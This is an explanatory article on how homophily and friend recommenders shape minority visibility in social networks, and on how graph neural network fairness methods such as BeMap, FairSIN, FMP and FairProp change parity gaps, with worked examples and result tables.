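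Karimi and colleagues compared the model with three real networks. The first was a co-authorship network of 280,200 computer scientists, with $h$ of about 0.56. Women were 23% of the scientists, and their share of the top ranks was about the same or somewhat lower. In a citation network of physics papers with strong homophily by topic, papers on the smaller topic were scarce in the top ranks. In a network of sex workers and their clients, which has no ties within either group, the smaller group was over-represented in the top ranks.

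Avin and colleagues found a sharper drop among computer scientists linked by supervision. Women made up about 21% of the 434,232 people but less than 15% of those with at least two ties, most of whom had become supervisors. Homophily was modest, with 8% fewer mixed-gender ties than expected from each gender's number of ties. The drop could also come from women leaving academia earlier, as Avin and colleagues mention, or from supervisors belonging to older cohorts, which included fewer women.

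### Recommenders tested on recorded or artificial networks

In 2018 Ana-Andreea Stoica, Christopher Riederer and Augustin Chaintreau examined how recommenders would affect women's visibility on Instagram. According to Martineau (2018), in *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women*, they used data on 550,000 users, collected before the platform suggested friends of friends, and calculated whom two common methods would have recommended. Adamic-Adar scores pairs by their common contacts, and the other method takes a random walk of two steps.

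Women were 54% of the users. Martineau gives figures of 48% for women and 52% for men with at least ten likes or comments. These are probably their shares of the people who reached that level, since they add up to 100%. Among people whom the methods would have recommended at least ten times, the figure for women fell to 36% with Adamic-Adar and 30% with the random walk.

Women were at a disadvantage although they were the majority, because men favoured their own gender more than women did. Men were 1.2 times as likely to engage with men's photos as with women's, and women were 1.1 times as likely to engage with women's photos as with men's. Such small differences can affect who becomes most connected. If these factors are corrected for group size, the formulas of Karimi and colleagues imply that women make up 50% of the people whose ties grow tenfold and 46% of those whose ties grow a hundredfold.

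The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018) adds that men's stronger homophily persisted after the researchers controlled for how much content people posted, though this does not rule out differences in the photos themselves. The researchers also proved that random-walk recommendations lower the minority's share of ties in a growing network with a minority and homophily. The Instagram figures were calculated from recorded data, so they show whom the methods would have suggested, not whom users would have followed.

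*Link recommendations* (2022), a later simulation study, found less uniform effects. It applied five recommenders to artificial networks with a 30% minority and gave each person 30 recommendations. Three of them, including personalised PageRank and a version of Twitter's method, mostly left the minority's visibility unchanged, but lowered it more often than they raised it. Collaborative filtering, which suggests the contacts of people with similar contacts, could raise or lower it drastically, while node2vec caused smaller changes.

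*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which appears to include the same study, concludes that four of the five methods reduced the minority's visibility more often than the majority's. For three of them, the losses occurred mainly when each group preferred the other, a condition that gives the minority an initial advantage. A recommender can therefore reduce a minority's visibility even without homophily. Node2vec was the only method that did not favour people who already had many followers.

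### Effects on live platforms

Twitter launched its "Who to Follow" recommendations on 30 July 2010 and made them available to all users within about a week. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) compared the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after. New follows rose from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day. Accounts with up to 10,000 followers gained followers about 15% faster than before, and accounts with more than 100,000 gained them 50% faster.

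Su and colleagues attribute the advantage of popular accounts to a difference between how often they are recommended and how fast they grow without recommendations. They prove that in a random network, a friend-of-friend recommender suggests accounts in proportion to their followers, so an account with 10,000 followers appears 100 times as often as one with 100. Without recommendations, popular accounts on Twitter had gained followers at a rate less than proportional to their size. Users were also more likely to follow a suggested account if it was popular.

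This is good evidence that a real recommender changed a network, because the launch date had little to do with other events and Twitter released no other major product at the time. Su and colleagues measured popularity but did not compare demographic groups. If a minority holds few of the most popular accounts, as in the table above, a similar recommender would probably give it less than its share of the extra followers.

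Randomised experiments also show that suggestions and the information shown with them affect which ties form. In *Tendencies toward triadic closure* (2025), researchers followed social media users from accounts they controlled and varied whether the user and the account already shared a connection. A shared connection made users 35% more likely to follow back. Twitter's recommendations named shared contacts, which may have made users still more likely to accept friends of friends.

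*A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (2022) analysed experiments that used LinkedIn's "People You May Know" feature to randomly vary the number of weak ties that more than 20 million people had. Weak ties, which connect people who are not close, increased job mobility. A platform's recommendations can therefore influence who finds work. The experiments did not vary whether ties crossed group lines.

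### The case for recommending similar people

People may prefer contacts like themselves. In the email records that Kossinets and Watts studied, each shared attribute raised the odds of a tie by 26%, even among people with a common contact. If a platform suggested dissimilar strangers, users might ignore the suggestions, and their experience could get worse.

Evidence on how much people value their existing ties is less favourable to this argument, at least for gender. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) ranked how much users valued each of their connections. Men on Facebook valued their connections with men 3.4 percentiles lower than those with women, while the value women placed on connections with women and with men did not differ significantly. Ties to partners and relatives may explain part of this, and the finding may not hold for race or for strangers whom a platform suggests.

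People also differ in how much variety they want. W. P. Carey Magazine's *Why can't we be friends* describes a study in which Olivia Liu Sheng and colleagues adjusted the diversity of friend recommendations to each user, and users became more likely to accept them. A rule that gave everyone more variety, or everyone less, would overlook these differences.

The other argument concerns minorities, whose members may struggle to find each other. *Stronger together?* (2024) describes how ties within a group foster cohesion and belonging but can also limit access to opportunities in the rest of the network.

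The effect on visibility depends on who receives the same-group suggestions. The model of Karimi and colleagues allows the two groups to differ in homophily. For a minority of 20%, it gives these shares of all ties:

| Who favours their own group (h = 0.8) | Minority's share of all ties |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% |
| Only the minority | 27% |
| Only the majority | 13% |
| Both groups | 16% |

If recommendations acted like these preferences, helping minority members find each other would raise the minority's share of ties, and showing majority members more of their own group would lower it. A platform that applied the same rule to everyone would do both, and the minority would end up with a smaller share than under no preference, because most newcomers belong to the majority.

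## What happens when the edges or the averaging are changed

If averaging over edges that mostly connect members of the same group widens the gap between groups, then changing the edges or the averaging should narrow it. Researchers have built many remedies that do this, and each one also tests the mechanism. A remedy that only undoes the effect of the edges should return the gap to its size in a model without the graph. If the gap shrinks further, the remedy has also removed a difference that came from the features.

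### Dropping same-group edges

FairDrop, which Indro Spinelli and three colleagues proposed in 2021, randomly removes edges during training, removing same-group edges more often than mixed ones. The model then averages over a less divided network.

In a network like Pokec-z, most same-region ties have to be dropped before averaging stops making region easier to guess. An average user there has about 17 friends from the same region and one from the other. With these ties, the formula for one round of averaging gives a 3.9-fold increase in the ratio of distance to noise. Dropping half of the same-region ties lowers the factor to 2.6. It reaches 1, meaning no increase, only when two of the 17 are left.

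The results on Pokec-z fit this. Lin and colleagues measured a parity gap of 9.46 points with FairDrop and 8.86 with a plain GCN, a difference well within the variation between runs. Accuracy fell from 70.6% to 67.5% with FairDrop. FairDrop did somewhat better on the graphs that link similar records, lowering the gap from 8.51 to 6.80 points on Bail and from 17.92 to 14.23 on Credit. Lin and colleagues ran the competing methods with the default settings from their published code, so better tuning might have helped FairDrop.

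### Sampling a balanced neighbourhood

BeMap, Lin and colleagues' own method, goes further. In each pass through the training data, it chooses which neighbours a person's average will include, counting the person as part of the neighbourhood:

- If both groups are present, BeMap keeps equal numbers from each.
- If everyone belongs to one group, it keeps a random quarter of the neighbours, but at least four.

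Among the six friends, only Chloe and Dan have a friend in the other age group. BeMap would average Chloe's value with Dan's and leave out Ana and Ben, so Chloe and Dan would both have 0.5 on the video app feature. Ana, Ben, Eva and Filip have too few friends for BeMap to drop any, so their values stay at 0.67 and 0.33. The difference between the two age groups' averages falls from 0.39 to 0.22, but the ages of four of the six people are as easy to guess as before.

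When BeMap has a choice of neighbours, it prefers those with mixed surroundings. It gives each neighbour $j$ a weight of

$$\frac{1}{|N_0(j)-N_1(j)|+1}$$

where $N_0(j)$ and $N_1(j)$ count the members of each group within two steps of $j$. A friend surrounded by 30 people from one region and 28 from the other gets a weight of 1/3. A friend surrounded by 60 and 2 gets 1/59, and is about 20 times less likely to be chosen.

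On Pokec-z, BeMap cut the parity gap from 8.86 to 0.74 points and the opportunity gap from 7.81 to 1.55, while accuracy fell from 70.6% to 68.9%. Because BeMap changes only which neighbours enter the average, this is good evidence that the averaging produced most of the gap in that experiment. Lin and colleagues also tested a version that sampled neighbours with equal probability instead of weighting them by their surroundings. Its gap was 4.98 points, compared with 1.45 for the matching weighted version. Both direct friends and friends of friends therefore seem to matter, as one would expect in a two-layer GNN.

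Part of the fall in the gap may come from the model having less evidence about individuals, which can make its predictions more uniform. BeMap's rule discards a lot of that evidence. For a user with 17 friends from the same region and one from the other, it keeps only the friend from the other region. The AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, also fell, from 76.4% to 72.3%.

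This loss is hard to avoid because the same edges carry both useful and sensitive information. Most friendships in Pokec-n join users with the same label, so a method that removes same-region friendships also removes many that help predict the label. In link prediction experiments, Marey and colleagues found that a remedy works only if it addresses the source of bias present in the graph.

### People with no ties to the other group

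Many users have no mixed friendships to sample. *FairSIN* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 46,134 of the 66,569 users in Pokec-n (69%) have no friend in the other region. The share would be about 46% if every friendship had the same chance of crossing regions. In Pokec-z, the actual share is 63%. In the Bail graph, only 32 of 18,876 people have no mixed links.

For these users, BeMap can only reduce the number of neighbours. Someone with 18 friends, all from the same region, keeps four or five of them. Averaging then multiplies the ratio of distance to noise by a little over 2 instead of 4.4, which still makes the person's region easier to guess.

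Yang and colleagues argue that dropping edges or masking features also removes information that has nothing to do with the sensitive attribute, so their method, FairSIN, adds information instead. Its simplest version gives mixed edges more weight than same-group edges. This lowered a GCN's gap only from 3.75 to 2.56 points on Pokec-n and from 3.95 to 3.53 on Pokec-z. One likely reason is that the extra weight doesn't help users who have no mixed edges.

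A second version estimates the missing neighbours. It trains a small neural network on people who have friends in the other group, to predict those friends' average features from a person's own. It then adds $\delta$ times this prediction to each person's features before the GNN averages them. Suppose a feature has mean +1 in group A and −1 in group B. If the predictions are perfect, the means become $1-\delta$ and $-(1-\delta)$, so they are equal at $\delta = 1$. Larger values of $\delta$ reverse the difference.

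The predictions depend on how clearly a person's own features indicate their group. If a feature has means of ±0.2 and noise of 1, the best prediction from that feature cancels only about 4% of the difference. The correction is therefore weakest where the features reveal little about the group, although averaging can still amplify what they do reveal.

The full version of FairSIN repeats the correction in each layer and adds a discriminator, a second network trained to predict the sensitive attribute. The GNN is trained to make those predictions fail. The table shows the parity gaps of a GCN using different parts of the method.

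| Version | Pokec-n | Pokec-z | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 3.75 | 3.95 | 6.85 |
| Correction only | 2.22 | 2.73 | 5.65 |
| Discriminator only | 2.51 | 1.98 | 5.93 |
| Both | 0.57 | 1.49 | 4.56 |

Accuracy rose slightly on all three graphs with the full method, for example from 68.6% to 69.3% on Pokec-n. Since the discriminator alone did about as well as the correction alone, the results do not show that adding features from the other group is what made predictions fairer.

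Yang and colleagues also measured how well a predictor could guess the sensitive attribute before and after message passing. Correcting the features made the attribute harder to guess, but message passing made it easier, whether or not the features had been corrected. These results support the mechanism more directly than the gaps do.

### Equal rates through false positives

Several remedies seem to have closed the gap on the Credit graph, where 78% of card users have the positive label, by giving nearly everyone the same prediction. In *FairGSE*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured the false positive rate, the share of people with a negative label who get a positive prediction.

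| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 75.7% | 14.63 points | 46.0% |
| FairSIN | 77.9% | 0.52 points | 99.8% |
| FairGP | 78.0% | 0.74 points | 84.7% |
| DAB-GNN | 77.0% | 1.61 points | 78.4% |
| FairGSE | 75.1% | 5.09 points | 41.5% |

FairSIN has a small gap and good accuracy, but a model would get exactly the same accuracy, 77.88%, by predicting that nobody will default. A positive prediction must mean that a user will pay, because 78% is the share of users who did not default, although Ye and colleagues describe FairSIN as labelling nearly all customers as defaulters. Of every 1,000 users, about 221 default. A lender using the plain GCN would approve about 102 of these defaulters, while a lender using FairSIN would approve all but one.

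The parity and opportunity gaps cannot reveal this problem, which also affected Qian and colleagues' rule for choosing between versions of a model.

FairGSE, Ye and colleagues' method, learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every existing edge. Training favours weights that increase an entropy measure, which is high when people in the same group have similar numbers of ties and many ties cross between groups. The training objective also keeps the reweighted graph close to the original to preserve useful structure.

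Ye and colleagues give theorems that limit the parity gap and the false positive rate. The limit on the parity gap is

$$\Delta_{SP} \le \sqrt{2\,(H^{max} - H)}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the graph and $H^{max}$ is meant to be its largest possible value. But for a graph of $n$ people, $H$ cannot exceed $\log_2 n$, while their formula for $H^{max}$ gives $\log_2 n$ plus the entropy of the group sizes, which is 1 for two equal groups. The limit is then at least $\sqrt 2$, or 141 percentage points, for any graph. The limit on the false positive rate adds a further positive term, so it is uninformative in that case too.

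The case for FairGSE therefore depends on the experiments. On Credit, it reduced the parity gap by about two thirds without raising the false positive rate. On Pokec-n, where the two labels are about equally common, it lowered the false positive rate from 27.1% to 18.5% and raised accuracy from 69.7% to 71.1%. The parity gap there fell from 1.68 to 0.90 points, a change within the variation between runs.

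### A fairness penalty inside the averaging

FMP, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, keeps all the edges and changes the averaging. Other researchers had shown that the averaging in many GNNs is a step towards solving an optimisation problem, which looks for vectors that are similar between neighbours. FMP adds a penalty for differences between groups:

$$\min_{\mathbf{F}}\; \frac{\lambda_s}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(\mathbf{F}^\top\tilde{\mathbf{L}}\mathbf{F}) + \frac12\|\mathbf{F}-\mathbf{X}\|_F^2 + \lambda_f\,\|\bar{\mathbf{p}}_1-\bar{\mathbf{p}}_0\|_1$$

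$\mathbf{X}$ holds everyone's vectors before averaging, $\mathbf{F}$ holds them afterwards, and the matrix $\tilde{\mathbf{L}}$ encodes who is connected to whom. The first term is small when neighbours have similar vectors. The second keeps $\mathbf{F}$ close to $\mathbf{X}$. The third is the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, $\bar{\mathbf{p}}_1$ and $\bar{\mathbf{p}}_0$.

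Each round of FMP begins with ordinary averaging, which mixes in part of each person's starting vector. FMP then adds the difference between the groups' average predictions to a running correction, capped at $\lambda_f$, and uses that correction to push the two groups' vectors in opposite directions.

In Jiang and colleagues' own experiments, FMP lowered the parity gap of a GCN from 3.25 to 0.81 points on Pokec-z and from 3.48 to 0.66 on Pokec-n, while accuracy fell by about one point. On the NBA graph, the gap fell only from 23.70 to 18.92. The no-graph model had a gap of 22.37 points on that dataset, so most of the gap did not come from the edges.

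Lin and colleagues' comparison had a different result on the NBA graph, where the plain GCN had a gap of only 4.00 points and FMP raised it to 31.41. On Pokec-z, FMP lowered the gap from 8.86 to 5.03 points and had the highest accuracy of all the methods (72.1%). On Bail, it raised the gap from 8.51 to 22.43 points and was only 57% accurate.

The penalty may fail in this way because it applies to average probabilities, whereas the parity gap is calculated from counts of decisions. Kariotakis and Konar point out that the penalty makes the optimisation problem non-convex, so the procedure may not reach the best solution. They add that the result depends heavily on the settings. The NBA graph is also too small to settle the question, since the two papers' results for a plain GCN differ by almost 20 points.

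The next table compares four remedies on Pokec-z, each with region as the sensitive attribute and a GCN as the baseline.

| Paper | Remedy | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | BeMap | 8.86 | 0.74 | 70.6% | 68.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | FairSIN | 3.95 | 1.49 | 66.8% | 67.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues | FMP | 3.25 | 0.81 | 71.8% | 70.5% |
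| Ye and colleagues | FairGSE | 2.28 | 0.96 | 69.6% | 70.3% |

The starting gaps differ by a factor of almost four, but the final gaps are all between 0.7 and 1.5 points. BeMap's reduction is therefore much larger mostly because its starting gap was larger. The final gaps are also smaller than those of the no-graph models (1.61 points for Jiang and colleagues and 2.76 for Qian and colleagues). The remedies thus seem to remove slightly more of the gap than the edges added, though differences of a point or two are close to the variation between runs.

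### Equalising the group means after every round

FairProp, which Kariotakis and Konar published in October 2026, replaces the penalty with an exact rule. It builds on APPNP, whose averaging starts from a vector $\mathbf{h}_v^{(0)}$ computed from each person's own features. Each round has two steps:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_v = (1-\gamma)\sum_u S_{vu}\,\mathbf{h}_u^{(t)} + \gamma\,\mathbf{h}_v^{(0)}$$

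$$\mathbf{h}_v^{(t+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{h}}_v + \bar{\mathbf{h}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{g(v)}$$

The first step is the ordinary APPNP round, which averages over neighbours with weights $S_{vu}$ and mixes in a fraction $\gamma$ of the starting vector. The second step shifts everyone in a group by the same amount, the overall mean $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ minus the mean of person $v$'s group, $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{g(v)}$, so that every group has the same mean. Kariotakis and Konar use ten rounds and usually set $\gamma$ to 0.1.

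Suppose Mia and Noah belong to group A, and Olga and Pavel to group B. Mia is friends with Noah, Noah with Olga, and Olga with Pavel. Each person has a single number, and the averaging gives equal weight to a person's own number and each friend's number.

| Person | Group | Start | Round 1, averaged | Round 1, shifted | Round 2, averaged | Round 2, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | A | 6 | 4.65 | 3.60 | 3.10 | 2.88 |
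| Noah | A | 3 | 3.00 | 1.95 | 2.82 | 2.60 |
| Olga | B | 0 | 1.80 | 2.85 | 2.25 | 2.47 |
| Pavel | B | 3 | 1.65 | 2.70 | 2.80 | 3.02 |

In the first round, Mia's average with Noah is 4.5, so her value becomes 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.65. Group A's mean is then 3.83 and group B's is 1.73, so FairProp subtracts 1.05 from everyone in A and adds 1.05 to everyone in B, which makes both means 2.78. The second round of averaging opens a new gap of 0.44, mostly because it mixes in the unequal starting values again. The second shift closes that gap.

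A model could also average ten times and shift once at the end, which would equalise the means just as exactly. Kariotakis and Konar object that a single shift ignores the graph and moves a small minority much further than the majority. When FairProp shifts after every round, later averaging spreads the corrections along the edges, so people with many friends in the other group move less than people surrounded by their own group.

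This advantage depends on differences within the groups. If everyone has the same number of ties and all members of a group have the same mix of neighbours, shifting after every round gives exactly the same result as shifting once. A minority of 10% then moves nine times as far as the majority under FairProp too.

### What FairProp achieved

The table shows FairProp's results for node classification, averaged over 20 runs.

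| Graph | Parity gap, APPNP | Parity gap, FairProp | Accuracy, APPNP | Accuracy, FairProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 5.2 | 0.7 | 67.6% | 67.2% |
| Pokec-n | 6.6 | 0.2 | 67.7% | 67.3% |
| Recidivism | 18.4 | 3.5 | 67.1% | 66.8% |
| Credit | 3.5 | 0.4 | 80.9% | 80.8% |

The gaps fell by a factor of 5 to 33, and accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points. None of the 14 fairness methods in the comparison had a smaller gap than FairProp on any of the four graphs, although one tied with it on Credit.

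These results are stronger evidence for the remedy than for the mechanism. The shift removes a difference between group means whether it came from the edges or the features, and the comparison doesn't include a model that ignores the graph. Kariotakis and Konar also use gender as the sensitive attribute on the Pokec graphs, whereas the other four papers use region. Friendships in those graphs divide very strongly by region, but not necessarily by gender.

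Some graphs with the same name also contain different data. Kariotakis and Konar's Recidivism graph has 6,172 defendants, while the Bail graph that Yang and colleagues use has 18,876. These differences in data and the choice of attribute help explain why papers report such different gaps for standard GNNs.

Kariotakis and Konar also used FairProp to predict a quantity, the completeness of a user's Pokec profile. For this task, equal group means guarantee equal average predictions. On Pokec-z, the difference between men's and women's average predictions fell from 0.091 to exactly zero, while the average error rose only from 0.199 to 0.200. On German credit scores, the error rose from 0.404 to 0.481, or to 0.448 with a relaxed version that tolerates a small difference between the means.

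For link prediction, Kariotakis and Konar used three citation networks. Scientific papers have no gender or age, so the researchers numbered the topics and split the papers into two groups by whether their topic number was odd or even.

| Network | Dyadic parity gap, APPNP | Dyadic parity gap, FairProp | AUC, APPNP | AUC, FairProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.908 | 0.897 |
| Citeseer | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.885 | 0.875 |
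| Pubmed | 0.081 | 0.003 | 0.957 | 0.942 |

FairProp kept over 98% of APPNP's AUC on each network. FairDrop lowered the gap less, to 0.022 on Cora and 0.060 on Pubmed, but had a higher AUC than APPNP. Several other methods brought the gap close to zero but lost much more AUC. FairWire, for example, had an AUC of 0.811 on Cora. Odd and even topics are a convenient test, but nobody gains or loses from parity between them. The results do not show how FairProp would affect friend recommendations in a network that divides by ethnicity or class.

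### What equal means leave behind

Two groups with equal means can still get unequal decisions. After two rounds, the means of groups A and B are both 2.74. If a lender approves everyone with a score above 2.55, both members of A get a loan but only Pavel gets one in B, a parity gap of 50 points. This may be why a gap of 3.5 points remains on Recidivism.

Equal means don't hide who belongs to which group either. Mia and Noah are both within 0.2 of the mean, and Olga and Pavel are both further away, so a rule based on that distance identifies everyone's group. Such a rule nearly always exists for groups of two, but distance from the mean can also reveal membership in large groups. If two equal groups have the same mean and their spreads are 1 and 3, the best rule identifies a person's group correctly 74% of the time. Spreads can easily differ in a social network, because averaging removes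 less noise for a group whose members have fewer friends.

The citation networks are probably a clearer example. Cora has seven topics, and papers mostly cite others on the same topic, so a model that predicts citations well has to distinguish topics. FairProp's AUC on Cora is almost as high as APPNP's, which suggests that its vectors still separate the topics. Knowing a paper's topic is enough to know whether that topic's number is odd or even.

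Kariotakis and Konar tested a further penalty on the spread within each group. In link prediction, it brought the gap to zero only when it was strong enough to pull all the vectors towards a single point, which made the AUC collapse. They report accuracy and gaps but not whether a classifier can still guess the group from FairProp's vectors, which could be checked with the classifier test that Lin and colleagues ran on Pokec-z.

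### Learning without the sensitive attribute

All the methods described so far use people's sensitive attributes. BeMap needs them to balance a neighbourhood, and FairProp needs them to compute the group means and to make each prediction. Under FairProp, two applicants with identical vectors after averaging get different scores if they belong to different groups, which discrimination law may not allow in areas such as lending. Many organisations also don't hold these attributes, because users have not disclosed them or the law restricts collecting them.

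Some methods do not require everyone's sensitive attributes. FairGNN works when only some people's attributes are known, and FairINV, from 2024, does not use them. FairINV divides people into inferred groups during training and trains the model to make predictions that hold across those groups, so that one model can be fair with respect to several attributes at once.

The results for FairINV are mixed. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, its parity gap was smaller than a plain GCN's on Pokec-n (1.01 against 1.68 points) but larger on Pokec-z (4.75 against 2.28). On Credit, it lowered the gap from 14.63 to 4.85 points, but its accuracy was 57% and its false positive rate was 71%. In Kariotakis and Konar's experiments, it had a larger gap than APPNP on three of four graphs, though this comparison is less direct because the underlying models may differ.

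Inferring groups also brings back the privacy problem. If a platform estimated Maria's group to treat her fairly, it would create the information she had refused to give. Wrong estimates could also make the correction unfair, because FairProp would shift a misclassified person in the wrong direction.

### When parity is the wrong target

Most of these remedies aim at parity, which forces some wrong decisions when the groups' true rates differ. The lender with perfect foresight, for example, approves 80 of 100 younger applicants and 50 of 100 older ones. To approve equal numbers without changing the total, the lender has to approve 65 from each group, rejecting 15 younger applicants who would repay and approving 15 older ones who would not. The parity gap falls from 30 points to zero, but an opportunity gap of 19 points opens, because all the reliable older applicants get a loan and only 81%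 of the reliable younger ones do.

Whether this is an improvement depends on why repayment rates differ. If older applicants have more often failed to repay because lenders charged them higher interest, equal approval rates may be fairer than accurate predictions. If the difference has nothing to do with past treatment, equalizing approval rates denies loans to reliable people because of their age. The remedies provide no way to tell which case applies. Kariotakis and Konar acknowledge that enforcing fairness involves a trade-off when the sensitive attribute is correlated with the label, and that a small gap does not guarantee that a system is equitable.

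This conflict does not arise in the Pokec graphs, at least for region. Their labels hardly depend on region, so a model can nearly equalise its predictions across regions without making many more mistakes. The small losses of accuracy there are weak evidence that losses would also be small in lending or criminal justice, where true rates can differ much more between groups.
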